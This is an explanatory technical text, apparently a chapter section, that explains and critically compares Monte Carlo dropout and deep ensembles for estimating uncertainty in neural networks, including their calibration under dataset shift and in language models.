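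A simpler approach is to approximate the posterior with a normal distribution. This requires a covariance for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a matrix with a trillion entries. Treating the weights as independent leaves only a million variances, but MacKay had already observed that his approximation needed the covariances for uncertainty to rise far from the data.

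### How dropout approximates a posterior

Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting. For each training example, it keeps each unit with probability p and sets the others to zero, so the network cannot rely on any particular combination of units. After training, all units stay on, and the software multiplies their outgoing weights by p to keep the signal about the same size as in training. The network then gives one prediction, with no measure of how much it depended on particular units.

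Gal and Ghahramani's argument starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related. They chose

$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\, p(b)\, \sigma(w^\top x + b)\, \sigma(w^\top x' + b)\, dw\, db$$

where σ is an activation function such as the ReLU. Replacing the integral with an average over a finite number of random draws of w and b leaves one quantity σ(wᵀx + b) per draw, which is exactly what a hidden unit computes. The Gaussian process then becomes a network with random weights. Feeding one process into the next gives a deep Gaussian process, which corresponds to a network with several layers.

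The posterior over these random weights is still too hard to compute, so Gal and Ghahramani used variational inference. This method chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member q(ω) closest to the posterior. In their family, the weight matrix of layer i is

$$W_i = M_i\, \text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

M_i is a matrix learned in training, and each z_ij is a random variable that is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. A zero removes a column of the matrix, which has the same effect as switching off one unit. A random draw from q is therefore the trained network with some units switched off.

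Training should minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior. Up to a constant, this equals

$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y|X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\, \|\, p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term is low when networks drawn from q fit the training outputs Y well, and the second is low when q stays close to the prior.

Both terms turn out to be familiar. The first is a sum over training examples, and a single random draw of the weights gives an unbiased estimate of each part of the sum. Computing that estimate means running the example through the network once with random units off and measuring the usual loss, as dropout training does. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, or weight decay. After rescaling, the objective becomes

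$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} E(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda \sum_i \big(\lVert M_i \rVert^2 + \lVert m_i \rVert^2\big)$$

where E is the loss, ŷ_n is the output with random units off, m_i contains the biases and λ is the strength of the weight decay. This is the ordinary dropout objective. On this reading, a developer who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted an approximate posterior.

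The match is not exact, because a distribution concentrated on isolated points is infinitely far from a normal prior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a longer derivation, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave each point a normal spread so narrow that a computer would round it to zero, and ignored the large constant this produces. Foong and colleagues note that the dropout objective is therefore not strictly a variational bound, although it is often called one.

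### Computing a prediction and its uncertainty

The procedure for a network that predicts a number is:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. Run a new input through the network T times, with dropout still on and different units off each time.
3. Use the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Compute the variance of the T outputs and add a noise term, 1/τ. The sum is the predictive variance.

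The variance across runs represents epistemic uncertainty, and the noise term represents aleatoric uncertainty. The derivation links the noise to the weight decay:

$$\tau = \frac{p\, l^2}{2 N \lambda}$$

Here N is the number of training examples and l is a length-scale that the analyst chooses. A short length-scale suits functions that change quickly.

Suppose five runs for one input give 20, 22, 19, 25 and 24. The prediction is their mean, 22, and the variance of the outputs is 5.2. With p = 0.8, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0002, τ is 2 and the noise term is 0.5. The predictive variance is therefore 5.7, so the standard deviation is 2.4. For a more familiar input, the runs might give 21.8, 22.1, 22.0, 22.3 and 21.8. The prediction is again 22, but the standard deviation is only 0.7, and most of that comes from the noise term.

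For classification, the user averages the softmax probabilities over the runs. Suppose the logit of class A exceeds that of class B by 8 in one run and by 4 in another, but is 3 lower in a third. A single network with the average gap of 3 would give class A a probability of 95%. The three runs give it 99.97%, 98% and 5%, which average 68%.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel on suitable hardware, but the total computation still grows in proportion to the number of runs.

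### What the first experiments found

Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier measurements and used them to extrapolate. No network reproduced the yearly cycle. Far beyond the data, an ordinary dropout network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. MC dropout's prediction was similarly poor but had a large standard deviation. The uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. The choice of activation function therefore affects how much the estimated uncertainty increases on unfamiliar inputs.

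For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet on MNIST with dropout before its last layer and showed it twelve increasingly rotated images of the digit 1. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Across 100 runs, the logits for different digits were far apart for the upright image, but their ranges overlapped in the middle of the sequence. Some runs gave the digit 5 a very high probability there and others a very low one. Gal and Ghahramani suggested asking a person to label such an image. They demonstrated this with a single digit and did not measure how often the spread across runs separates right answers from wrong ones.

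A larger comparison used ten regression datasets and networks that mostly had a single hidden layer of 50 units. The table shows the average log likelihood on test data for five of the datasets. This score rises with the probability density the model assigns to the true value, so both overconfidence and needlessly wide predictions lower it. Probabilistic backpropagation and the older variational method both keep a mean and a variance for each weight.

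| Dataset | Examples | Older variational method | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Year of a song | 515,345 | −3.62 | −3.60 | −3.59 |

MC dropout had the highest log likelihood on all ten datasets, though often by a small margin. On Boston housing, its lead of 0.11 means that it typically assigned about 12% more probability density to the true price. The standard errors were 0.06 and 0.09, so this difference alone would not be convincing. The same network without dropout scored −2.59, close to probabilistic backpropagation's score, because much of the score depends on a well-chosen noise term. Training ten times longer improved MC dropout's score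 on the energy data from −1.99 to −1.72, a much larger gain than its lead over probabilistic backpropagation.

Gal and Ghahramani also tested the method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Their simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. A standard agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest and otherwise acts at random. The dropout agent instead used Thompson sampling. Before each action, it ran its network once with random units off and took the action rated highest in that run, so it explored most where the ratings varied from run to run.

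After an initial 25 batches of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches, while the standard agent took 175. But the dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani explained that it was still sampling random moves, whereas the standard agent had stopped exploring.

### Separating noise from lack of knowledge

In the original method, the noise term is the same for every input. But a depth estimate, for example, is noisier at the edge of an object or on a reflective surface. Kendall and Gal (2017) trained networks with two outputs, a prediction f(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), on the loss

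$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma^2(x)$$

The network can learn to predict the noise variance without noise labels. Increasing the predicted variance from 1 to 9 lowers the loss from 4.5 to 1.6 if the error is 3, but raises it from 0.13 to 1.11 if the error is 0.5. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance only for the kinds of input on which it tends to make large errors.

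At test time, Kendall and Gal kept dropout on and used

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_t(x)^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_t(x)\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

In the example with five runs, the epistemic part is 5.2. If the network's estimates of the noise variance are 1, 2, 1, 3 and 3, the aleatoric part is 2 and the total is 7.2.

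Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) checked this separation in *Concrete Dropout* using artificial data with known noise. They generated points along a straight line, added noise with a standard deviation of 1, and trained networks on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points. As the number of points increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached 1.

Their test points came from the same distribution as the training points. The model learns to estimate noise as a function of the input, and training does not constrain that function on unfamiliar inputs. This may be why the aleatoric measure also rose on indoor scenes in Kendall and Gal's road-scene experiment.

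### Uses in medicine and robotics

Leibig and colleagues (2017) applied MC dropout to networks that diagnosed diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. They ranked the photographs by uncertainty and referred the most uncertain ones for further inspection. Britain's National Health Service recommended that a screening test detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 80% of those without it. The networks exceeded both levels on the remaining photographs after referring between 0% and 20% of cases, depending on the network and the difficulty of the task. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), a summary on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, credited the work with showing that MC dropout remained useful in complex diagnostic models.

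Referral works if the network's mistakes are concentrated among its uncertain cases. Suppose a network misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of these mistakes are among the 200 most uncertain cases. Referring those 200 to a doctor leaves 40 mistakes among the other 800 patients, which is an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. This requires the uncertainty estimates to rank cases well for the kind of patient the clinic normally sees. Leibig and colleagues found that the estimates responded less dependably to unfamiliar images, and that this response varied with the task.

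In robotics, Kahn and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict from camera images whether a robot would hit an obstacle. The robot needed some collisions to learn from, but slow ones do less damage, so their planner added a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted risk. Suppose the network predicts a 5% risk in both a familiar corridor and a new one, but the standard deviation across its predictions is 1 percentage point in the familiar corridor and 10 in the new one. If the planner adds twice the standard deviation, it treats the risks as 7% and 25%, and the robot moves more slowly in the new corridor. In tests with a small drone and a radio-controlled car, the method reduced dangerous collisions during training. It combined dropout with several networks trained on resampled data, so the result does not show how much dropout contributed.

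### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread from dropout need not. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the spread unchanged if the dropout rate and regularisation are fixed. This is because training minimises an average loss, which duplicating the data does not change.

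For example, suppose a network has 50 hidden units that each output 1 for a particular input, and the correct answer for that input is always 1. With half of the units off at random and no weight decay, giving every unit a weight of 1/25.5 minimizes the loss. The network's outputs then have a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.14, whether it was trained on ten examples or ten million. Adding units would reduce the spread, even though it provides no new information about the answer.

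Gal, Hron and Kendall, who thanked Osband for discussions that led to their work, replied that the dropout rate itself should depend on the data. They let training choose it. If r is the dropout rate of a layer with K inputs, the divergence from the prior contains the term −K·H(r), where

$$H(r) = -r \log r - (1 - r)\log(1 - r)$$

This term pushes the rate toward 0.5, where H is highest. But the objective divides it by the number of training examples, so as the data grow, its influence fades and the loss on the training examples pushes the rate toward zero. Ordinary training cannot adjust a rate that only determines whether a unit is on or off, so they replaced the on/off variable with a continuous one that is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

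In the experiment with the straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. They also fell in a control task where an agent balanced a pendulum on a cart. The agent's uncertainty decreased as it gained experience, and its total reward matched that of an earlier agent with a fixed rate of 0.1. On a road-scene dataset, learned rates improved calibration and slightly raised a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, from 67.2 to 67.4.

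Tuning the rate answers the objection about duplicated data, but Osband and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it is to exact inference. They also raised a problem for reinforcement learning that no dropout rate can fix. Many agents learn the value of a situation by matching their estimate of the value of the next one. If the first situation always leads to the second without a reward, the two values should be equally uncertain. But if the second value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an agent trained with the usual squared loss learns a value of 10 with no uncertainty for the first.

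### Whether the approximate posterior has the right shape

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, objected to the approximating distribution itself. Whatever the data are like, dropout places peaks at the trained weights and at every version of them with some entries set to zero. The many peaks that Gal and Ghahramani had described are therefore not necessarily an advantage over a single normal distribution.

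If two weights have trained values of 3 and 0.1, and dropout removes each half of the time, their standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.05. Even if the data determined the first weight precisely and the second hardly at all, dropout gives the first thirty times as much uncertainty. Training can balance the sizes of the weights against the spread they cause, but it can't set a weight's uncertainty separately from its size.

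Le Folgoc and colleagues illustrated this with a ten-weight regression model for which they could compute the exact posterior, a normal distribution with one peak. MC dropout replaced it with 1,024 separate functions, one for each combination of weights kept or dropped. None of them was the true function, so the approximation assigned it a probability of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite, compared with 3.2 for independent normal distributions and 0.8 for the best normal distribution with covariances that they tried.

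The infinite divergence is weak evidence about the quality of predictions, because any approximation made of a finite number of networks would have one. Users mostly need the spread of the outputs to be right, and many different distributions over weights can produce similar outputs. The argument about the location of the peaks is a more serious objection, because it gives a reason to expect the spread of the outputs to be wrong too. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggested interpreting dropout as a change to the model instead, with a prior under which many weights are zero.

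### Confidence between clusters of data

If a training set has two separate clusters of inputs with nothing between them, a good model should be more uncertain in the gap. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot express this with MC dropout if dropout does not also remove inputs.

The proof is short. With fixed first-layer weights, each hidden unit has a fixed activation a_i(x), which is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The variance of the output comes only from the output weights w_i and the constant b:

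$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \text{Var}[w_i]\, \max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}[b]$$

Each squared term is a convex function of x, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two points on its graph. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so for any prior, training method or dropout rate, the variance at a point between two inputs is no higher than the larger of the variances at those inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere between them.

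They confirmed that exact inference does not have this defect. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process that represents an infinitely wide network both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near the data. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as near the data.

Deeper networks are more flexible. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, MC dropout can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances. But in their trained networks, the standard deviation in the gap was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. The training objective therefore seems at least partly responsible for the low uncertainty.

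To test whether this mattered on real data, they used active learning, in which a model chooses the examples for people to label. Each model began with five labelled examples from a dataset on ship propulsion and then added 50 more, each time choosing the example with the highest variance. The table compares the final error with that of models trained on randomly chosen examples. The data are scaled so that always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

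| Model and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Using uncertainty to choose which examples to label cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds but tripled the error of MC dropout with one hidden layer. The dropout network kept selecting examples from the same clusters because labelling them did not reduce its uncertainty there, the failure Osband had warned about. MC dropout had the best log likelihood on ship propulsion data in Gal and Ghahramani's comparison, where the test examples were a random sample of the dataset. A good score on such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty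 will be right elsewhere.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more encouraging results for deep networks. A network with three hidden layers showed considerable uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while a network with one layer showed little. But these networks used independent normal distributions over the weights, and the experiment involved choosing how much influence to give the prior, so it does not show that dropout networks would behave the same way. Foong and colleagues considered their own results most relevant to inputs with few dimensions, where new inputs more often fall between known ones.

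### Use in 2025 and 2026

MC dropout spread quickly because it works with already trained networks. In 2021, Le Folgoc and colleagues called it a mainstream method in medical imaging, and it is still a common baseline for networks that take little compute to run many times.

Dropout is harder to use for estimating uncertainty in large language models. Developers often pretrain these models without it, so switching units off afterwards damages a network that was never trained to work without them. Twenty runs also take about twenty times as much computation as one. Researchers more often sample several answers from an unchanged model, as Nakkiran and colleagues did in 2025. Unlike dropout, this method keeps the weights fixed and varies only the choice of words. If a model has firmly learned one wrong answer, every sample will repeat it, even if other networks that fit the training data equally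 well would have answered differently.

Researchers debate what epistemic uncertainty means, and MC dropout captures only one of the proposed meanings, the disagreement between versions of a network. Even in that sense, the quality of the estimate depends on the versions that dropout happens to produce. If they all make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, the estimated uncertainty will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

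## Deep ensembles and how the methods compare on shifted data

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same data. These networks share no weights, unlike the versions of a network that MC dropout compares, which share most of theirs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Three years later, it did best in a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data.

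### How a deep ensemble works

Each network trains on a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule compares a predicted distribution p with the outcome y. Written as a loss ℓ, it is proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\ell(p, y)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\ell(q, y)\big], \quad \text{with equality only if } p = q$$

The negative log likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, but the absolute error is not. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of p has an expected absolute error of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so a network trained on absolute error would learn to predict the event with certainty. The expected NLL is lowest at p = 0.7, the true probability.

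The procedure for a classifier is:

1. Give several networks (five by default) different random starting weights.
2. Train each one on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule.
3. Run a new input through all the networks and average their class probabilities.
4. Use the highest averaged probability as the confidence, and the differences between the networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

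Suppose five networks trained on digits are given an image of a letter, and each assigns 96% probability to one digit and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The ensemble averages these probabilities, so its confidence is 96% if all five networks predict 1, but only 39% if two predict 3, two predict 8 and one predicts 5.

For regression, each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble's variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, the same sum that Kendall and Gal computed from dropout runs.

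Older ensembles often used bagging, which trains each model on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the training data made the networks different enough without it. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss. This helped on MNIST but had little effect on SVHN once the ensemble had several networks.

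### Tests against MC dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the regression datasets on which Gal and Ghahramani had tested MC dropout. The table gives the average NLL on test data, where lower is better. The middle column is for a single network that learns a noise variance for each input.

| Dataset | MC dropout | One network, learned noise | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
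| Concrete strength | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Ship propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Protein structure | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The largest gains came mainly from learning the noise level. MC dropout used one noise level for all inputs, and on the ship propulsion data a single network that learned a level for each input did as well as the ensemble. On the energy data, learning the noise accounts for about three fifths of the improvement over MC dropout. The ensemble's predictions on that data were less accurate than MC dropout's, with a typical error of 2.09 against 1.66, probably because it trained on the NLL instead of the squared error.

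Disagreement between networks alone underestimated the uncertainty. When five networks learned to predict only a song's release year, without a noise variance, their 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true years.

On ImageNet, a single network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. An ensemble of five lowered these to 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten to 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the improvement came from going from one network to five.

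The tests on unseen classes measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters. MC dropout gave many letters an entropy near 0, which means it assigned nearly all the probability to one digit. Adding networks to the ensemble raised its entropy on letters much faster than adding runs raised MC dropout's. The result was similar for networks trained on the house numbers in SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. On a mixture of digits and letters, MC dropout's accuracy was low even among its most confident predictions, while the ensemble's was much higher.

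In reinforcement learning, the counterpart is the bootstrapped Q-network, which Osband and colleagues introduced in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). A Q-network estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The bootstrapped version has several output layers, or heads, on top of shared layers, and each head learns its own estimates. The agent picks one head at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so it can carry out a plan whose reward comes only after many steps. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout agent drew a new version of its network before every action, so it could abandon such a plan after one step.

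### Why the networks disagree, and when they share an error

Networks trained from different random starting weights reach different solutions, whose predictions have to match only where there are training examples. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) describe an ensemble as a rough approximation of the Bayesian posterior, with one spike at each solution. Many other approximations describe the neighbourhood of a single solution in more detail, whereas an ensemble covers several solutions but ignores the uncertainty around each. Hoffmann and Elster therefore propose widening the spikes into normal distributions, which increases the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

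The networks still have the same training data, architecture and training method, so some of their errors will be the same. Suppose that each of M networks has an average error of zero with variance s², and that the errors of any two networks have a correlation of r. Then

$$\text{squared error of the average} = s^2\Big(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\Big), \qquad \text{variance across networks} = s^2 (1-r)\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

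where both are expected values. With s² = 100, r = 0.8 and five networks, the averaged prediction has a squared error of 84, but the variance across networks is only 16. Adding more networks cannot reduce the squared error below 80. The disagreement measures only the part of the error that the networks do not share.

When tested on NotMNIST letters, the digit networks agreed most on I, which looks like a 1, and on some forms of J. They disagreed most on letters that looked unlike any digit. An ensemble can therefore miss an unfamiliar input if it resembles a known class and all the networks give it that label.

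### The 2019 comparison on graded shifts

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether uncertainty estimates that are good on ordinary test data stay good as the data change. They used these tasks:

- MNIST digits, increasingly rotated or moved sideways.
- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of strength.
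- Messages from ten newsgroups, with ten other newsgroups as shifted data and sentences from an unrelated collection as fully unfamiliar data.
- A set of 37 million online advertisements, where the model predicts whether a user will click. To create a shift, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values at random.
- DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, with 60 unseen classes as unfamiliar data.

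The comparison included an ordinary network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a mean and a variance for each weight. It also included versions of dropout and SVI that take less computation because they apply only to the last layer.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruptions got stronger. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 combinations of corruption and strength. The upper-quartile column mostly represents severe shifts. The table has no figure for SVI on ImageNet because SVI was too hard to train at that scale.

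| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| MC dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| SVI | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

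On CIFAR-10, MC dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble in the median case, but the ensemble did much better under severe shifts. The ensemble was also the most accurate method on corrupted images. On both datasets, it had the best Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Its median score on CIFAR-10 was 0.299, against 0.349 for MC dropout and 0.392 for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, MC dropout had a worse median Brier score (0.754) than the ordinary network (0.733) despite its lower ECE.

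Results on the other tasks were less uniform. SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits were strongly shifted. It did not keep this advantage on the larger tasks, so MNIST results are a poor guide to them. On the newsgroup messages, only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on shifted text than on familiar text. On the advertisements, the ensemble had the best Brier score until more than 60% of the categorical values were random, when MC dropout overtook it. The ensemble's median ECE on the advertisements was 10.0%, no better than the ordinary network's 9.7%.

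Every method did poorly on the bacteria. Ovadia and colleagues mixed known and unknown classes and looked only at predictions made with at least 90% confidence. The ensemble was the best method, but fewer than 65% of its predictions in this group were correct.

### Why a fixed temperature fails and an ensemble holds up better

A temperature fitted on ordinary validation data does not account for the extra overconfidence that a shift causes. In Ovadia and colleagues' results, this temperature improved calibration on most of the corrupted images, but it left more and more of the error uncorrected. On the shifted advertisements it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

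An ensemble can lower its confidence on individual inputs without refitting. Suppose five networks in a two-class problem each make every prediction with 95% confidence, but fog has reduced their individual accuracy to 70%. If all five make the same errors, the ensemble is also 95% confident and 70% accurate. If they make errors independently, its accuracy rises to 84%, because the majority outvotes many individual errors, and its average confidence falls to 72%. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence by raising accuracy and lowering confidence, and in this extreme case it makes the ensemble underconfident. Real ensembles lie between the two cases, and their calibration depends on how many errors their networks share.

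An ensemble of ten networks also takes ten times the computation and storage of a single network, while MC dropout trains and stores only one. Ovadia and colleagues found that larger ensembles of up to 50 networks helped a little, but that five networks gave most of the benefit.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble contains many more parameters than a single member, so its advantage might come from its size. Ovadia and colleagues trained ordinary and dropout networks with twice as many filters and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium or high levels of shift. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) instead compared ensembles with single networks that were about equally good on ordinary test data.

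In one test, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected images of the same classes. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two equally good ensembles.

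Abe and colleagues then plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles followed the same trends as single networks in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. An ensemble did better on shifted data than its members, but no better than expected of a single network with the same performance on ordinary data.

Their third argument concerns disagreement itself. Let U be one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, so that U is 0 for a certain prediction. For an ensemble,

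$$U(\text{average prediction}) = \text{variance across networks} + \text{average } U \text{ of the networks}$$

If one network gives a class 90% and another gives it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, and U is 0.5. Of this, 0.32 comes from disagreement and 0.18 from the networks' own uncertainty. If both give 50%, U is again 0.5, but all of it comes from the networks' own uncertainty.

Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble's networks disagree almost no more on shifted images than on ordinary ones when the individual networks are equally uncertain. Disagreement rose on shifted data mainly because each network was unsure about more images. If disagreement identified unfamiliar images, it should be higher on shifted images even at equal uncertainty, and they showed that this does happen with exact Bayesian inference. They advised caution in treating an ensemble's disagreement as epistemic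 uncertainty.

The shifted images in these tests all belonged to known classes, so the results do not contradict the earlier finding that ensembles disagree about letters. They are also compatible with the 2019 test of wider networks. A network with twice as many filters could not match an ensemble of ten in that test, but a different single network might. Abe and colleagues acknowledged that such a network is not always easy to train, and they still recommended ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance. Given their results, the main reasons to choose between an ensemble and a single network are cost and convenience.

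### Newer comparisons on images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 networks on real shifts instead of artificial corruptions. Their eight tasks included X-rays from other hospitals, tissue samples stained by other methods and wildlife photographs from new places. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated on the shifted data than their members, whichever correction method was used. Ensembles of foundation models (networks pretrained on very large datasets) that had been fine-tuned on each task gave the best results. After a further test, the researchers attributed the foundation models' advantage to pretraining rather than size.

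Temperature scaling each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the averaged prediction, but often a higher one on ordinary data. The example with five networks suggests why. If each network is right 95% of the time at 95% confidence and their errors are independent, the ensemble is right 99.9% of the time at an average confidence of 91%. The ensemble is therefore underconfident on ordinary data, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes.

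Roschewitz and colleagues found a way to improve a single network's calibration on shifted data with less computation. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the validation data used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten validation images was usually enough, even for medical images. Temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data, which also used them. However, the photographs worsened calibration on ordinary data for several tasks, and for ensembles they often worsened it on shifted data too.

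Ensembles did not help in a test on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of 16 pretrained networks fixed and trained a linear classifier on the features of each. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of strength. The table gives average accuracy over four datasets.

| Corruption | None | Level 3 | Level 5 |
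|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Average ECE was below 4% on clear images for both satellite and general-purpose networks. Under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 32% to 82%, almost always because of overconfidence. Neither temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images nor an ensemble of five classifiers counteracted this overconfidence. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

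The ensemble may have failed because its five classifiers all received features from the same fixed network. If cloud makes those features resemble the wrong class, every classifier receives the same misleading evidence. Lehmann and colleagues also found that networks pretrained on satellite images changed their features less under corruption than general-purpose networks did, and made more confident errors. The experiment therefore tested a kind of ensemble that needs little compute and that developers often use with foundation models. It provides little evidence about networks trained separately from the start.

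It also shows that the ranking of the 16 networks by ECE on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), likewise calls calibration on ordinary data a weak predictor of calibration under shift. It recommends comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from the extra training.

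### Language models under shift

A deep ensemble of large language models would require pretraining several of them, so researchers usually estimate uncertainty from a single model. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested calibration methods based on agreement between a model's answers, fitting each method on one group of languages, or one set of mathematics or general questions, and applying it to another. When the language changed, the best version had an ECE of 8%, against 14% for the model's own token probabilities. A second version, which adjusted the token probabilities, was well calibrated on data like those used to fit it. But when the type of mathematics problem changed, it did worse than the unadjusted probabilities, much as temperature scaling had on the shifted advertisements in 2019.

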